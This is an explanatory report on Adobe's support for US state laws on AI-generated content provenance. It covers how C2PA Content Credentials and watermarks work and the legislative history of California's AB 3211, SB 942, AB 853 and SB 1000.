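# Adobe's support for state deepfake and AI provenance legislation

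## What does Adobe want from laws on AI-generated content, and why?

Adobe is an American software company that makes Photoshop, Premiere and other programs for editing pictures and video. It also sells Firefly, a family of generative AI models that produce images and video from written instructions. Such tools have made it cheap to produce deepfakes, which are synthetic or manipulated media that falsely show a person saying or doing something, and US legislators have responded with various bills. Adobe has backed one type, which would require AI-generated content to carry provenance data showing where it came from and how it has changed. The best-known example is California's AB 3211, which Adobe supported in 2024 and which died without a final vote. Another California bill, SB 942, passed and took effect in August 2026 as the California AI Transparency Act.

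Adobe wants companies that offer generative AI to attach provenance data to what their models produce, and makers of cameras and phones to give users the option of attaching it. It wants large online platforms, such as social networks and search engines, to keep the data on the files people upload and let viewers see it. It also wants governments to use provenance data on their own photographs and videos.

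Adobe has a stake in these laws because it develops and promotes provenance technology. In 2019 it started the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI), a membership group that promotes the technology, and in 2021 it co-founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), the industry body that writes the technical standard. Adobe builds Content Credentials, signed provenance records that follow this standard, into its products. The CAI had more than 1,500 members in mid-2023, according to Adobe's written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2023), and over 5,000 two years later, according to Adobe's *How smart public policy can supercharge AI innovation and fuel growth* (2025).

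### How a Content Credential works

The program or device that makes a file also creates its credential. According to C2PA (2025), the tool first writes a set of assertions, which are statements about the file. Two assertions are required. One lists the actions performed, such as "created" or "edited". The other is a "hard binding", typically a hash, which is a short code computed from the file's data that changes if anyone alters that data. The tool then gathers the assertions into a claim and signs it with a cryptographic key. A certificate, of the kind web browsers use to confirm a site's identity, ties the key to a particular signer. The finished package is usually stored inside the file as metadata, alongside the picture or sound.

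When someone edits the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program writes a new record and lists the earlier file as an "ingredient", so the history accumulates. *Provenance*, Brooke's 2025 presentation to state legislators on Adobe's behalf, gives the example of a press photograph of Beyoncé from which an editor had removed her daughter with Photoshop's Generative Fill, an AI tool. The sample credential listed the camera maker, the Photoshop version, the newspaper, the time and the place, and disclosed that at least one element came from an AI tool.

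To read a credential, a checking program recomputes the hash, verifies the signature, and looks up whether the signer's certificate traces back to an authority on C2PA's trust list. A viewer on a supporting site sees a small icon and can click it for the details. The viewer then knows who vouches for the record and that nobody has tampered with it since. C2PA does not judge whether the record is true. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Frequently-asked questions* notes that if someone points a C2PA camera at an AI-generated picture, the camera signs the result as a photograph, because it cannot recognise what is in front of it.

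Even the protection against tampering has gaps. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a security analysis of the standard, points out that the check on the file ignores changes within an "exclusion range" of data. It also says that promotional material and public statements by C2PA's advocates have sometimes overstated what the technology delivers, so policymakers may trust it more than they should. This second criticism is more serious for Adobe because the company lobbies legislators.

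The most common failure is that the credential is lost. A screenshot is a new file with none of the original's metadata. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file also strip credentials.

Unlike metadata, a watermark can survive a screenshot, because it is a signal in the pixels or sound itself, usually an imperceptible one. But it holds very little data, and a determined person can remove or fake it. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials* therefore combines metadata and watermarks with fingerprints, which are codes that software computes from how content looks or sounds and uses to find near matches. The creating tool embeds a watermark containing a short identifier, computes the fingerprint, adds both to the credential, signs it, and stores a copy online. If the metadata later goes missing,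 a checker reads the identifier from the watermark, fetches the stored copy, and uses the fingerprint to confirm that the copy belongs to the content. This works only if someone stored a copy, which a photojournalist protecting a source may have good reason not to do.

Detection software looks for traces typical of AI output, such as odd noise patterns, and estimates whether AI made the file, without needing the creator's cooperation. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* stresses that C2PA does not detect AI output. It can only trace information that somebody deliberately added.

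### Proving what is authentic

Adobe's fullest statement of its policy case is the testimony that Andy Parsons, who runs the CAI, gave to a Senate forum on elections and democracy on 8 November 2023. In *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Parsons (2023) rejected detection because its error rates were too high for the public to rely on, and because it usually comes too late, since millions of people may have seen and believed a fake before anyone labels it. He also worried that once people know convincing fakes exist, they may stop believing real footage, and a detector that catches some fakes does little to help an honest photographer whom nobody believes.

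Parsons also had doubts about plain "AI" labels. He expected most content soon to contain some AI-generated pixels, and gave the example of a candidate who uses AI to remove a distracting background from a photograph of herself shaking hands with voters. A plain label would put that picture in the same class as a fabrication, even though the handshake happened. A credential would show what she had changed and let viewers judge for themselves. Four months earlier, Adobe had told the Judiciary Committee that the use of AI should be disclosed explicitly. The two positions are compatible, but Parsons's example explains why the company prefers a detailed history to a simple label.

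The approach is weakest when a file has no credential. Parsons wanted the public to learn to expect provenance on important news and to be sceptical of anything without it. That scepticism is justified only if honest publishers nearly always attach credentials and the credentials nearly always stay with the file, and neither was true in 2023. It can also disadvantage people with reasons to stay anonymous. The World Privacy Forum notes that missing C2PA metadata can itself lower the trust a system assigns to a file, and that not all creators want to be identified. Parsons openly accepted this trade-off, saying that creators could withhold what they liked and readers would trust them accordingly.

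### From a task force to legal duties

The first bill Adobe supported, the Deepfake Task Force Act, would have placed no requirements on companies. Senators Gary Peters and Rob Portman introduced it in 2021 to set up a group of experts under the Department of Homeland Security, who would plan how a provenance standard might reduce the spread of deepfakes, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Peters and Portman Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Create Task Force at DHS*. Broadband Breakfast reported Adobe's support in *Deepfakes Pose National Security Threat, Private Sector Tackles Issue* (2022). The bill reached the Senate calendar in May 2022, according to ProPublica's record of its progress, but never became law.

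By November 2023, Adobe wanted the law to impose obligations. Parsons asked Congress to make platforms keep provenance metadata on content wherever it travels, have election campaigns use the metadata, publish guidance for state and local governments, and adopt the metadata for the House and Senate's own material. He did not propose a legal duty for AI developers, which include Adobe; such a proposal came later. The table sets his requests beside Brooke's presentation and two Adobe blog posts, *5–Year anniversary of the Content Authenticity Initiative* (2024) and the July 2025 post, which Adobe published as the White House prepared its AI Action Plan.

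| Source | AI developers | Camera and phone makers | Online platforms | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsons, November 2023, to the US Senate | No request | No request | Keep provenance metadata | Use it in Congress; publish guidance for states |
| Adobe, October 2024 | Build provenance into their tools | No request | Carry and display it | Put provenance requirements into bills |
| Brooke, 2025, to state legislators | Attach it to wholly generated content; for modified content, attach it or give users a tool to do so | Let users attach it in the camera app | Retain it and give users access | Adopt Content Credentials; raise public awareness |
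| Adobe, July 2025, on federal policy | No request | No request | Preserve Content Credentials | Use them on official content |

All four include the demand on platforms. Only some include the demand on developers, perhaps because the audiences differ. The July 2025 post, for example, opens with a plea to fast-track AI innovation and warns against tight rules for every model above a certain size. Adobe does not support AI regulation in general. Brooke's slides also used a soft verb, "encouraging" developers, platforms and device makers to act, although the specific items beneath read much like the clauses of a bill.

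Her distinction between generated and modified content matters a lot to Adobe because its customers mostly edit. Under her second option, a Photoshop user who touched up a photograph with AI could have decided whether to attach a record. But in August 2026 Adobe began automatically attaching C2PA metadata to content that its tools generate or edit with AI. Adobe's *Generative AI content transparency* (2026) tells customers that they cannot turn this off because new transparency laws require it. Parsons and Brooke had both described Content Credentials as opt-in, but they are no longer opt-in for AI content made with Adobe's tools. The details Adobe lists are the AI system, the model, the time and a unique identifier, and they do not include the creator's name.

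### Why Adobe needs other companies to act

Even if Adobe puts a credential on every file that leaves Photoshop, it may achieve very little, because it doesn't control what happens to the file afterward. In October 2025, reporters for The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials, and posted it to eight large platforms. All eight stripped the credentials. Only YouTube gave viewers any disclosure, in a description they had to click to open. Google, Meta and Microsoft, whose services were among those tested, all sit on C2PA's steering committee.

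A larger audit in March 2026, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, found some improvement. A journalist posted more than 200 images and videos, made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, on five platforms that had promised to label AI-generated content. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Part of the problem was that Meta did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to the output of its own AI site. The audit counted labels, while the Post checked whether the underlying data survived, so the results are not directly comparable. In both tests, companies fell short of promises they had made voluntarily, which is Adobe's best argument for legal requirements.

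It also explains Adobe's interest in state legislatures. Congress had not imposed the platform duty that Parsons requested, but California's law covers large platforms from January 2027 and capture devices from 2028, according to *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (Office of Senator Josh Becker, 2026). One large state can change a product well beyond its borders. Adobe's August rollout went to whole product lines, with no separate version for Californians, though European rules due to start a day after California's gave Adobe a second reason for the broad rollout.

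### The commercial objection

Such a mandate would suit Adobe's business. The company helped write the leading standard, had years to build it into its software, and now sells services that use it. Adobe's *Content authenticity arrives for enterprises* introduces a paid service, Content Authenticity for Enterprise, that adds credentials to corporate marketing material. A law requiring everyone to handle provenance data would make such services more useful to customers and leave rivals with engineering work that Adobe had largely finished.

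Adobe replies that nobody has to buy anything from it. The specification is open, and the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) gives away the software for creating and reading credentials. Adobe has also released its watermarking tool, TrustMark, under a licence that permits free reuse, according to the CAI's *The three pillars of provenance that make up durable Content Credentials*. Competitors such as Google and Microsoft help govern C2PA, and a legal duty would bind Adobe too.

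This is a good answer to the suspicion that Adobe would charge others to comply, but a weaker answer to the concern about its head start. Free code still takes work to integrate, and a developer that wants checking programs to trust its credentials needs a certificate from an authority on C2PA's list. To get on the list of conforming products, it must also sign an agreement with C2PA and supply evidence that it meets the requirements. The head start therefore matters much more if a statute names the standard. Brooke's slides called for developers and platforms to handle "provenance data", a term that would admit a competing system. The July 2025 post called on governments to require that platforms preserve Content Credentials specifically. AB 3211 was closer to Brooke's approach because the June 2024 version left the choice of standards to the state's Department of Technology, according to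 the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024).

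## Why did Adobe back AB 3211 after its trade association had objected?

Adobe's support for AB 3211 became public in August 2024, within days of amendments that sharply narrowed the bill. Four months earlier, the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association whose members include Adobe and Microsoft, had objected to the broader version. The amendments met most of BSA's complaints and let AI developers use the kind of marking that Adobe had already built into its products. These changes are the most likely explanation for Adobe's support, although its public reasons were more general.

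### What the bill would have required

Buffy Wicks, a Democratic member of the California Assembly, introduced AB 3211 in February 2024. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, an advocacy group, sponsored it. In April the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarized the plan in three steps: label all artificial content, label real content too, and make large online platforms display the labels. AI developers would mark what their systems produced. Makers of cameras, phones and other recording devices would offer users a way to mark genuine footage. Social networks, search engines and similar services would read the marks and show them to viewers.

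Wicks kept this structure to the end but amended the bill six times, greatly changing the duties. The table compares three stages.

| | Spring 2024 | 24 June | 23 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark on AI output | "Imperceptible and maximally indelible" watermark | The same | Provenance data that is "difficult to remove or disassociate" |
| Content covered | Images, video, audio and text | Images, video, audio and text | Images, video and audio, from systems able to make realistic content |
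| Content without a readable mark | Platforms must try to detect AI content; users must declare it | The same | Platforms label it as having unknown provenance |
| Failures in the marking | Developers report them to the state within 24 hours | Within 96 hours, if material | No separate notice; test reports within 90 days of a test |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million or 5% of annual global revenue, whichever is greater | $500,000 if intentional or grossly negligent, otherwise $50,000 | $100,000 if intentional or grossly negligent, otherwise $25,000 |
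| Start | In stages, February 2025 to January 2026 | July 2026 | July 2026 |

The spring version of the bill would have banned the distribution of open-source AI systems if users could remove the watermarking function, which is hard to prevent when anyone can edit the code. The maximum penalty for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would have been $1 billion. The California Senate Judiciary Committee called the penalties "extremely excessive" in June, and Wicks agreed to reduce them. She also agreed to delay all of the bill's requirements until July 2026, which would give the technology time to improve and legislators a chance to revise the law before it took effect.

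The August amendments went further by accepting more ways to identify content. Earlier versions required a watermark designed, as far as possible, to identify the content even after someone had cropped or shrunk it. Metadata alone could hardly have met that test. The last version, the California Legislature's *California Digital Content Provenance Standards* (2024), also accepted digital fingerprints and metadata attached to the file, including with a digital signature. A Content Credential is signed metadata. A developer might still have needed a watermark as a backup, but Adobe's group was already promoting the use of metadata and watermarks together.

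Wicks also removed the clause requiring the state's Department of Technology to write regulations and adopt technical standards. The last version referred instead to "widely adopted and relevant industry standards". It did not name C2PA, but C2PA's standard was an obvious candidate. The change strengthens the commercial objection to Adobe's lobbying, because the law could have relied on the industry's standard without a state agency adopting it first.

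The bill did not include everything Adobe later asked for. It required developers to mark content that their systems had "significantly modified", as well as content made entirely by AI. For modified content, Brooke later proposed letting developers offer users a marking tool instead. The bill had no such option, so someone who used Photoshop's AI tools to change a picture substantially could not have opted out of the marking. Platforms had to display any provenance data they detected, but no separate clause stopped them from removing it.

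### One picture under two versions

Suppose someone uses an AI image generator to make a realistic photo of a collapsed bridge and posts it on a social network with five million Californian users.

Under the spring version, the generator would have put an invisible watermark in the picture, recording the AI system, the models behind it, the time, and which parts were synthetic. The network would have read the watermark and labelled the picture as fully synthetic. The person posting it would also have had to declare that it was AI-generated. If that person had removed the watermark, the network would still have had to use "state-of-the-art techniques" to detect and label the picture, and to disable that person's account if they had not declared it.

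Under the August version, the generator could have attached signed metadata to the picture, provided the metadata was hard enough to remove. The first priority was to record that the picture was synthetic, followed by the AI provider's name and then, where feasible, the time and the parts that AI had made. The network would have shown a label that viewers could click to inspect the data. If the person had uploaded a screenshot and the network found no data in it, the label would have said only that the provenance was unknown. The network would also have added its own name, the date and time, and the phrase "unknown creation process".

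A genuine photograph of a collapse, taken on an older phone, would have received the same label. The bill's last version was much easier for platforms to comply with, but it gave viewers very little information about fakes whose makers hid their origin. It would have worked well only if honest photographers marked their pictures, which is why the duty on cameras and phones mattered so much to the plan.

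### When Adobe joined the supporters

The best evidence for when Adobe backed the bill is in the analyses that Senate staff write before a floor vote, which CalMatters' *AB 3211* (2024) reproduces. Each analysis lists supporters and opponents, with the date on which staff verified the list. Adobe is missing from the list of 15 August but appears on the list of 25 August, along with OpenAI and Digimarc, a company that sells digital watermarking. Wicks's two rounds of amendments came between those dates, on 22 and 23 August.

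This timing is consistent with the amendments having won Adobe over, but does not prove that they did. Adobe could have written at any point in those ten days, including before the new text appeared. The lists can also lag behind companies' positions. Digimarc's chief executive spoke in favour of the bill's approach at an Assembly hearing in April, and its chief product officer did so in the Senate in June, but staff did not list the company until late August.

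Adobe had also been involved with the bill before it was named as a supporter. Anne Perkins, its director of policy and government relations, said the company had supplied technical expertise on provenance technology to help create AB 3211 (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI, Microsoft, and Adobe Back California’s AI Watermarking Bill*). She did not say when Adobe had provided this help or which clauses it had worked on.

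Adobe's letter of support does not appear to be public. The Senate analyses quote the sponsor's arguments instead, so Perkins's statement to Jackson is the main evidence of Adobe's reasons. She said that the bill would allow "good actors to be trusted" while protecting people from harmful deepfakes, and that this was especially important in an election year. She also said that Adobe had "always been aligned with the goal" of AB 3211 and that "today's bill" was an effective framework for it. This sounds as if Adobe had liked the aim from the start and waited for a text it could accept. But she mentioned no amendment, and "today's bill" may only mean the bill under discussion.

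Microsoft's position is less certain. Jackson reported that TechCrunch had seen letters of support from Adobe and Microsoft, but Microsoft is not on the 25 August list. Its letter may have arrived after staff checked.

### BSA's objections, and a mistake in the press

On 9 April, BSA wrote to Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly's privacy committee, to offer the enterprise software sector's views on AB 3211 and a second AI transparency bill, AB 3050 (BSA, 2024). According to Jackson, BSA objected that AB 3211 would require developers to watermark too much content and to provide tools for checking watermarks, and that its system for notifications and reports was "unworkable".

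By late August Wicks had addressed most of these objections. The bill no longer covered text, and it exempted AI systems that could not produce realistic content. She had also dropped the requirements to report failures quickly and to warn other developers about them. Developers still had to provide a checking tool, but they could use another company's and limit access to protect its security. Jackson concluded that the amendments appeared to have satisfied the companies, a reasonable inference from the two versions of the bill.

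Neither the Assembly committee's April analysis nor the Senate Judiciary Committee's June list named Adobe as an opponent of AB 3211. The Assembly analysis named TechNet, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the California Chamber of Commerce, and the Senate list added only Oakland Privacy, a privacy group. Some outlets nevertheless wrote that Adobe had changed sides. PetaPixel's *Adobe and OpenAI Support California Bill Requiring Labels on AI Images* (2024) reported that the companies now backing the bill had initially opposed it and called it "unworkable" and "overly burdensome". ETCentric's *Bill Mandating GenAI Watermarks Gains Support in California* (2024) repeated the claim the next day. Jackson, however, attributes the word "unworkable" to BSA.

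The mistake is easy to understand, because all three companies have belonged to BSA. Wu's *BSA criticizes CA AB 1018 for overreach and unnecessary developer burdens* listed Adobe and OpenAI among BSA's members in August 2025. But a trade association's members have different interests, so its letter does not establish what any one of them wanted. Neither committee's list includes BSA itself, so the lists cannot rule out private criticism by Adobe either. BSA, to which Adobe belonged, objected to an early version of the bill, but there is no good evidence that Adobe did so in its own name.

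### Was the marking technically feasible?

The four industry groups lobbied together and opposed the bill from April to the end. They mainly argued that it would require technology that did not yet work well enough.

The trade groups' claim that nobody could watermark text was weak. CCIA's *Floor Alert CA AB 3211 Oppose as amended* (2024) made this claim about the April version of the bill, and the coalition repeated it to the Senate in June. The Senate Judiciary Committee noted that Google had announced a month earlier that its SynthID watermark could mark AI-generated text. But one company's tool did not show that every developer could comply, and Wicks eventually amended the bill so that it no longer covered text.

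The coalition had better evidence for its claim that people could remove watermarks. It cited researchers at the University of Maryland who had broken all the watermarking methods then available. Cropping, resizing or taking a screenshot could defeat some of them. TechNet (2024) therefore argued that watermarks helped honest people behave well but could not stop a bad actor from removing them and passing off a fake as real. Wicks replied that no system was perfect, but that watermarks, testing and mandatory disclosure would together make deception much harder, and that the standards would improve over time.

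That is a fair answer about stripped marks, since a law can be useful without catching every determined forger. It is less convincing against another Maryland finding. The researchers had also added fake watermarks to images, which could make a genuine photograph look AI-generated. A platform that fully complied with the law would then have misled its users. The bill addressed this only by requiring developers to test whether people could use their systems to add false provenance data to outside content.

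Digimarc, by contrast, thought compliance was feasible. In *Statement from Digimarc CEO, Riley McCormack*, McCormack (2024) said the necessary tools had been in wide use for years and companies could comply in "months, not years". He pointed out that a group of central banks had relied on Digimarc's technology for 25 years to protect their currencies. Digimarc stood to gain customers from the bill. Banknotes are also an easier case, because a few central banks control what goes on them, whereas AB 3211 needed platforms to read marks from many developers in files that anyone could have altered.

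The coalition's strongest argument was that the spring and June versions of the bill required platforms to recognise pictures made by other companies' AI even after the mark was gone. Platforms can mark pictures made by their own AI, but in 2024 they could not reliably recognise other companies' unmarked ones. Wicks conceded this point in August by requiring platforms to label only the data they could detect by technically feasible methods.

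The coalition still opposed the bill. On 26 August TechNet's *CA AB 3211 Senate Floor Letter Oppose* (2024) acknowledged "significant progress" but said that platforms would still have to detect and attach provenance data to millions of items a day. According to the letter, this might be nearly possible for images, but not for video or audio. The letter overstated the remaining duty, because platforms no longer had to work out whether AI had made an unmarked file. But they still had to add their name and the time to everything that users published, so the complaint about scale had some basis.

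TechNet also objected to the duty on recording devices. It said that only a handful of products, and perhaps no video cameras, could attach provenance data. It proposed requiring each manufacturer to offer at least one such product, so that customers who did not want the feature would not have to pay for it. Digimarc's product chief had argued the opposite in *Statement from Digimarc CPO Ken Sickles* (Sickles, 2024), calling it essential that devices could both add and read marks because people create and view all content on devices. TechNet's proposal would have been cheaper, but it would have left most genuine photographs unmarked, and platforms would have had to label them as having unknown provenance.

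This made more serious another of TechNet's warnings, that users might start to ignore labels if they appeared on everything. In the bill's first years, when few cameras could mark their pictures, nearly every holiday photograph would have carried the "unknown provenance" label. TechNet preferred to focus on the misuse of AI and require simple disclosure while federal agencies worked on national standards. It also feared that the test reports developers had to send to the Department of Technology would help attackers. The bill protected trade secrets but had no clause exempting those reports from public-records requests.

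Oakland Privacy had different concerns and asked Wicks to focus on especially troublesome content instead of imposing blanket requirements, and to use language that did not favour one technology. The August amendments partly met both requests by exempting systems that could not make realistic content and accepting methods other than watermarks, but the group still opposed the bill on 25 August.

The industry coalition made much the same case a year later against AB 853, in which Wicks revived the duties on platforms and devices. TechNet (2025) argued that rigid mandates were premature because C2PA and similar bodies were still developing their standards. Adobe, which co-founded C2PA, had supported a mandate in 2024.

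### How the bill ended

The Assembly passed AB 3211 on 22 May 2024 by 62 votes to none, with 18 members not voting. The bill still contained the 5% penalty and the compulsory watermarks at that point. It then cleared three Senate committees, by votes of 8–2, 10–2 and, on 15 August, 4–2.

The bill's cost to the state was one possible difficulty. The Senate Appropriations Committee warned that the Department of Technology might need tens of millions of dollars a year to carry out the law. The department's itemised estimate was about $3.1 million a year from the second year, though it expected to pay two to three times as much for similar staff if it had to hire consultants. Both figures appeared in the analysis of the June version, and staff repeated them unchanged after the August amendments had removed some of the department's work.

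On 31 August, the last day of the legislative session, the Senate moved AB 3211 to its inactive file, which holds bills set aside without a vote, at the request of Senator Gonzalez. The bill died when the session ended, and neither chamber had voted on the version that Adobe supported. The official entry includes no reason for the move. Five days before the move, TechNet had written that it looked forward to continuing the work "next year", so it may have expected the bill to fail, or only expected more amendments.

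## Did Adobe shape the California AI Transparency Act and the bills like it?

Adobe publicly backed AB 3211, which died in the same legislative session in which SB 942 became the California AI Transparency Act. Committee staff did not list Adobe among the supporters or opponents of SB 942 in April and June 2024, or of two bills that amended the act, AB 853 and SB 1000, in 2025 and 2026. Adobe's influence was probably indirect, through the standard it helped write and through free software that staff cited when they asked whether companies could comply.

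### What the 2024 act required

Josh Becker, a Democratic state senator, wrote SB 942, the *California AI Transparency Act*, and the governor signed it on 19 September 2024. The act applied to anyone who produced a generative AI system that was publicly accessible in California and had more than a million monthly visitors or users.

These "covered providers" had to put a latent disclosure, a hidden mark that software can detect, in the images, video and audio their systems created. The mark had to contain the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier, or link to a permanent web page with those details. It also had to follow widely accepted industry standards and, as far as technically feasible, be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove".

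Providers also had to offer users a manifest disclosure, a label that people can see or hear, though users could decline it. Finally, providers had to supply a free tool where anyone could upload a file or paste a link for help assessing whether that provider's system had made or altered the content. The tool was not allowed to reveal personal information stored in the file.

A provider that licensed its system to another company had to require by contract that the licensee keep the hidden marks working. If the provider learned that the licensee had disabled them, it had 96 hours to revoke the licence. The penalty was $5,000 per violation, and each day counted separately, so a failure that lasted a year would cost about $1.8 million.

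The act placed no duties on social networks, search engines or camera makers, all of which AB 3211 would have covered. It also left out AB 3211's requirement for test reports to the state. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) described SB 942 as progress on the first step of the three-step plan, labelling artificial content, whereas AB 3211 attempted all three. Committee staff also called AB 3211 "far more prescriptive", because in June 2024 it still required watermarks. Becker had deliberately not specified a method of marking in SB 942.

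That choice suited Adobe because a provider could argue that signed metadata met the requirements of SB 942, while it could hardly have met those of AB 3211 at the time. Adobe may therefore have seen less need to comment on Becker's bill, although this is a guess.

Becker's first version had been much tougher. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), it would have required visible labels, covered text, and made providers register with the state. Oakland Privacy, which also had doubts about AB 3211, objected that AI detection tools were unreliable and had flagged parts of the US Constitution as likely AI-generated. The Assembly committee's staff replied that each provider had to recognise only its own system's output. A provider could do this by reading its own marks or keeping a hash of everything its system made.

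### Adobe's missing position

The Senate Judiciary Committee had received no letters supporting the bill by April 2024. By June, the supporters were the children's educational rights group PERK Advocacy and Transparency Coalition.ai, which campaigns for AI transparency laws. TechNet, NetChoice, CCIA and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill and argued for federal standards instead of a "state by state approach".

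On 24 August, the four groups moved to neutral on SB 942. Hoffman, Daylami and colleagues (2024), in *SB 942 (Becker)*, told the senator that his amendments and the delayed start had eased their concerns about feasibility. Two days later, TechNet was still urging senators to reject AB 3211. Only AB 3211 included duties on platforms, which probably explains much of the difference. The letter to Becker was written on behalf of the associations and names no member companies, so even membership of TechNet would not show what a company wanted from the bill.

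Adobe's absence from the June list is weak evidence that it stayed out of the debate. Staff listed the company as a supporter of AB 3211 only in late August, and a letter on SB 942 could have arrived just as late. Formal lists also leave out private meetings. Senator Josh Becker's office says he worked extensively with technology companies and standards organisations, but does not name them. Still, neither analysis lists a position from Adobe on SB 942.

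### How Adobe complied

Adobe now automatically attaches C2PA metadata that closely matches the details the act requires, although the company's guidance does not name California's law. Adobe also records whether AI generated the content or only edited it. It marks output from other companies' models when customers use them inside Adobe's software, and it marks text, which the California act does not cover.

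Customers can upload a file to Adobe's Inspect page to see whether it carries the metadata. For visible labels, Adobe points them to watermarking features that its applications already had.

Adobe chose to mark edited content, which the 2024 act did not clearly require. The act's clause on hidden marks covered content "created by" a provider's system, but its licensing clause referred to content the system "creates or alters", so it was unclear whether a real photograph retouched with AI needed a mark. European law may explain Adobe's choice. The EU AI Act, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) quotes it, calls for machine-readable marks on output that AI has "generated or manipulated". The two sets of rules also influenced each other. The chairs of the European working group on marking said that California's act had been instrumental in helping them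 define and negotiate their code of practice.

It is less clear whether Adobe's marks are durable enough. The company calls its metadata "durable", but uploading a file to a platform can remove it. Adobe doesn't mention an invisible watermark as a backup in its guidance, although its CAI promotes using both. If Adobe relied on metadata alone, the state's Attorney General could argue that a more durable mark was technically feasible.

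### AB 853 and the duty to keep credentials

Wicks revived AB 3211's duties on platforms and devices in AB 853, which the governor approved on 13 October 2025, according to the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025). AB 853 also delayed the start of Becker's act from January to 2 August 2026, though Becker's office gives the date as 1 August.

The Senate Rules Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) sets out the new duties. From January 2027, platforms with more than two million monthly users must detect provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, tell users about it, and let them inspect it. They must not knowingly strip the data where keeping it is technically feasible. Sites that offer AI models for download must not knowingly host systems that lack the required hidden marks. Makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders must build marking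 into devices first produced for sale in California from 2028, and switch it on by default, where feasible.

Adobe had asked for the ban on stripping more consistently than for anything else, and AB 3211 had no such clause. The rule for cameras goes further than Brooke's request for an optional feature.

Yet Adobe is not listed among the bill's supporters or opponents in July or September 2025. Truepic, which sells image verification technology, and Consumer Reports registered their support. Opponents included TechNet, the Consumer Technology Association and, by September, the Recording Industry Association of America. The Consumer Technology Association argued that the tools for complying with the bill were not yet widely available. It had also published its own provenance standard, so C2PA was not the only possible basis for the law. TechNet's *Floor Alert* added that the bill did not settle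 who would be liable when someone later modified content.

Adobe's indirect influence is easiest to see in the debate over feasibility. In April 2025, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection asked whether the technology needed for AB 853 existed. They pointed to C2PA, naming Adobe as a member, and to the CAI's free code for adding provenance data to images, video and audio. They acknowledged that platforms without compatible software could strip the data, and suggested essentially the same remedy as the CAI, which is to use invisible watermarks or fingerprints linked to an online database.

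The staff were more cautious about cameras. Nikon and Leica had developed cameras that could attach provenance data, but no smartphone on the market could. The staff expected the free code, together with a legal duty, to push manufacturers to add the feature. They also thought cameras were a promising target for regulation, because relatively few companies make them, while anyone can alter an open-source AI model.

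For platforms, the obstacle was often unwillingness. The staff noted that Meta was already reading C2PA data to label AI content but did not let users see the data. When The Washington Post ran its test six months later, every platform it tested stripped the credentials, which showed how much their practices would have to change. Neither that test nor Indicator's March 2026 audit of labels measured compliance with AB 853, because the platforms' duties under it had not yet begun.

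### The 2026 amendments

Becker wrote SB 1000 to fix his own act before it took effect, but missed that deadline. The Senate passed the bill 33 to 1 in May 2026, and the Assembly passed it 72 to 0 on 25 August. It became law on 30 September, according to CalMatters (2026), and took effect immediately, so the original text applied for about two months. SB 1000 also ended any pending lawsuit over conduct that the new text allowed.

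| | Act as passed in 2024 | After SB 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Providers covered | Those with over one million monthly visitors or users | All whose systems are publicly accessible in California |
| Content edited with AI | Unclear whether it needs a hidden mark | Needs one, except after minor changes such as cropping or sharpening |
| Visible label | Provider must offer one | No duty |
| Checking tool | Provider must supply one | Provider may send users to another company's tool |
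| Personal information | Tool must not show it | Tool may show it if the person concerned consents |
| Hidden mark's format | Consistent with widely accepted industry standards | Compliant or interoperable with widely recognised industry standards |

Becker gave two main reasons for these changes. One was a mismatch between the existing laws. AB 853 required platforms to read provenance data only if it followed a widely adopted standard, but SB 942 did not clearly require AI developers to produce data that platforms could read. SB 1000 therefore redefined provenance data as information in a format that complies with, or can work with, such a standard. This strengthens the position of C2PA without naming it. However, the legislature calls for "technologically agnostic" laws in its findings, and a rival format that could work with widely recognised standards would still qualify.

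His other reason was that a visible "AI" label encourages people to treat everything without one as authentic and everything with one as suspect. Parsons had made a similar argument against plain labels in 2023, but that does not prove Becker took it from Adobe. ForensicVB, a supporter of SB 1000, told the committee that offenders were reportedly labelling real images of child sexual abuse as AI-generated so that investigators would give them lower priority.

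The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which had sponsored both of Wicks's bills, wanted to keep the visible labels, arguing that they remained the most accessible way for consumers to learn where content came from. This is a serious objection to the approach Adobe favours, because a hidden record helps only people whose platform displays it or who check for it themselves.

In Parsons's example, the candidate uses AI to remove a distracting background. The amended act does not list removing a background as a minor change, so the AI tool must attach a hidden mark to the picture. The mark must indicate that AI altered the picture rather than created it, but it need not specify what changed. The June 2024 draft of SB 942 would have required the mark to identify the parts that AI had created or altered, but the legislature dropped that requirement before passing the bill. A full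 Content Credential can hold a more detailed history than California requires.

The candidate also cannot decline the mark. SB 1000 does not include the opt-in tool that Brooke had proposed for modified content, which is some evidence that Adobe did not dictate the text. Other changes suited Adobe better. The checking tool may now show a creator's name, which Content Credentials can carry, if the creator consents. Senate staff explained that some users might want the attribution.

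No organisation formally opposed SB 1000, and none of the analyses from April to August listed Adobe as a supporter. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) recorded that TechNet would support the bill if Becker amended it. TechNet welcomed the removal of the visible-label duty but asked for an exemption for AI systems supplied to businesses. The exemption would have mattered to Adobe, which sells AI tools to corporate marketing departments, but the final text does not include it.

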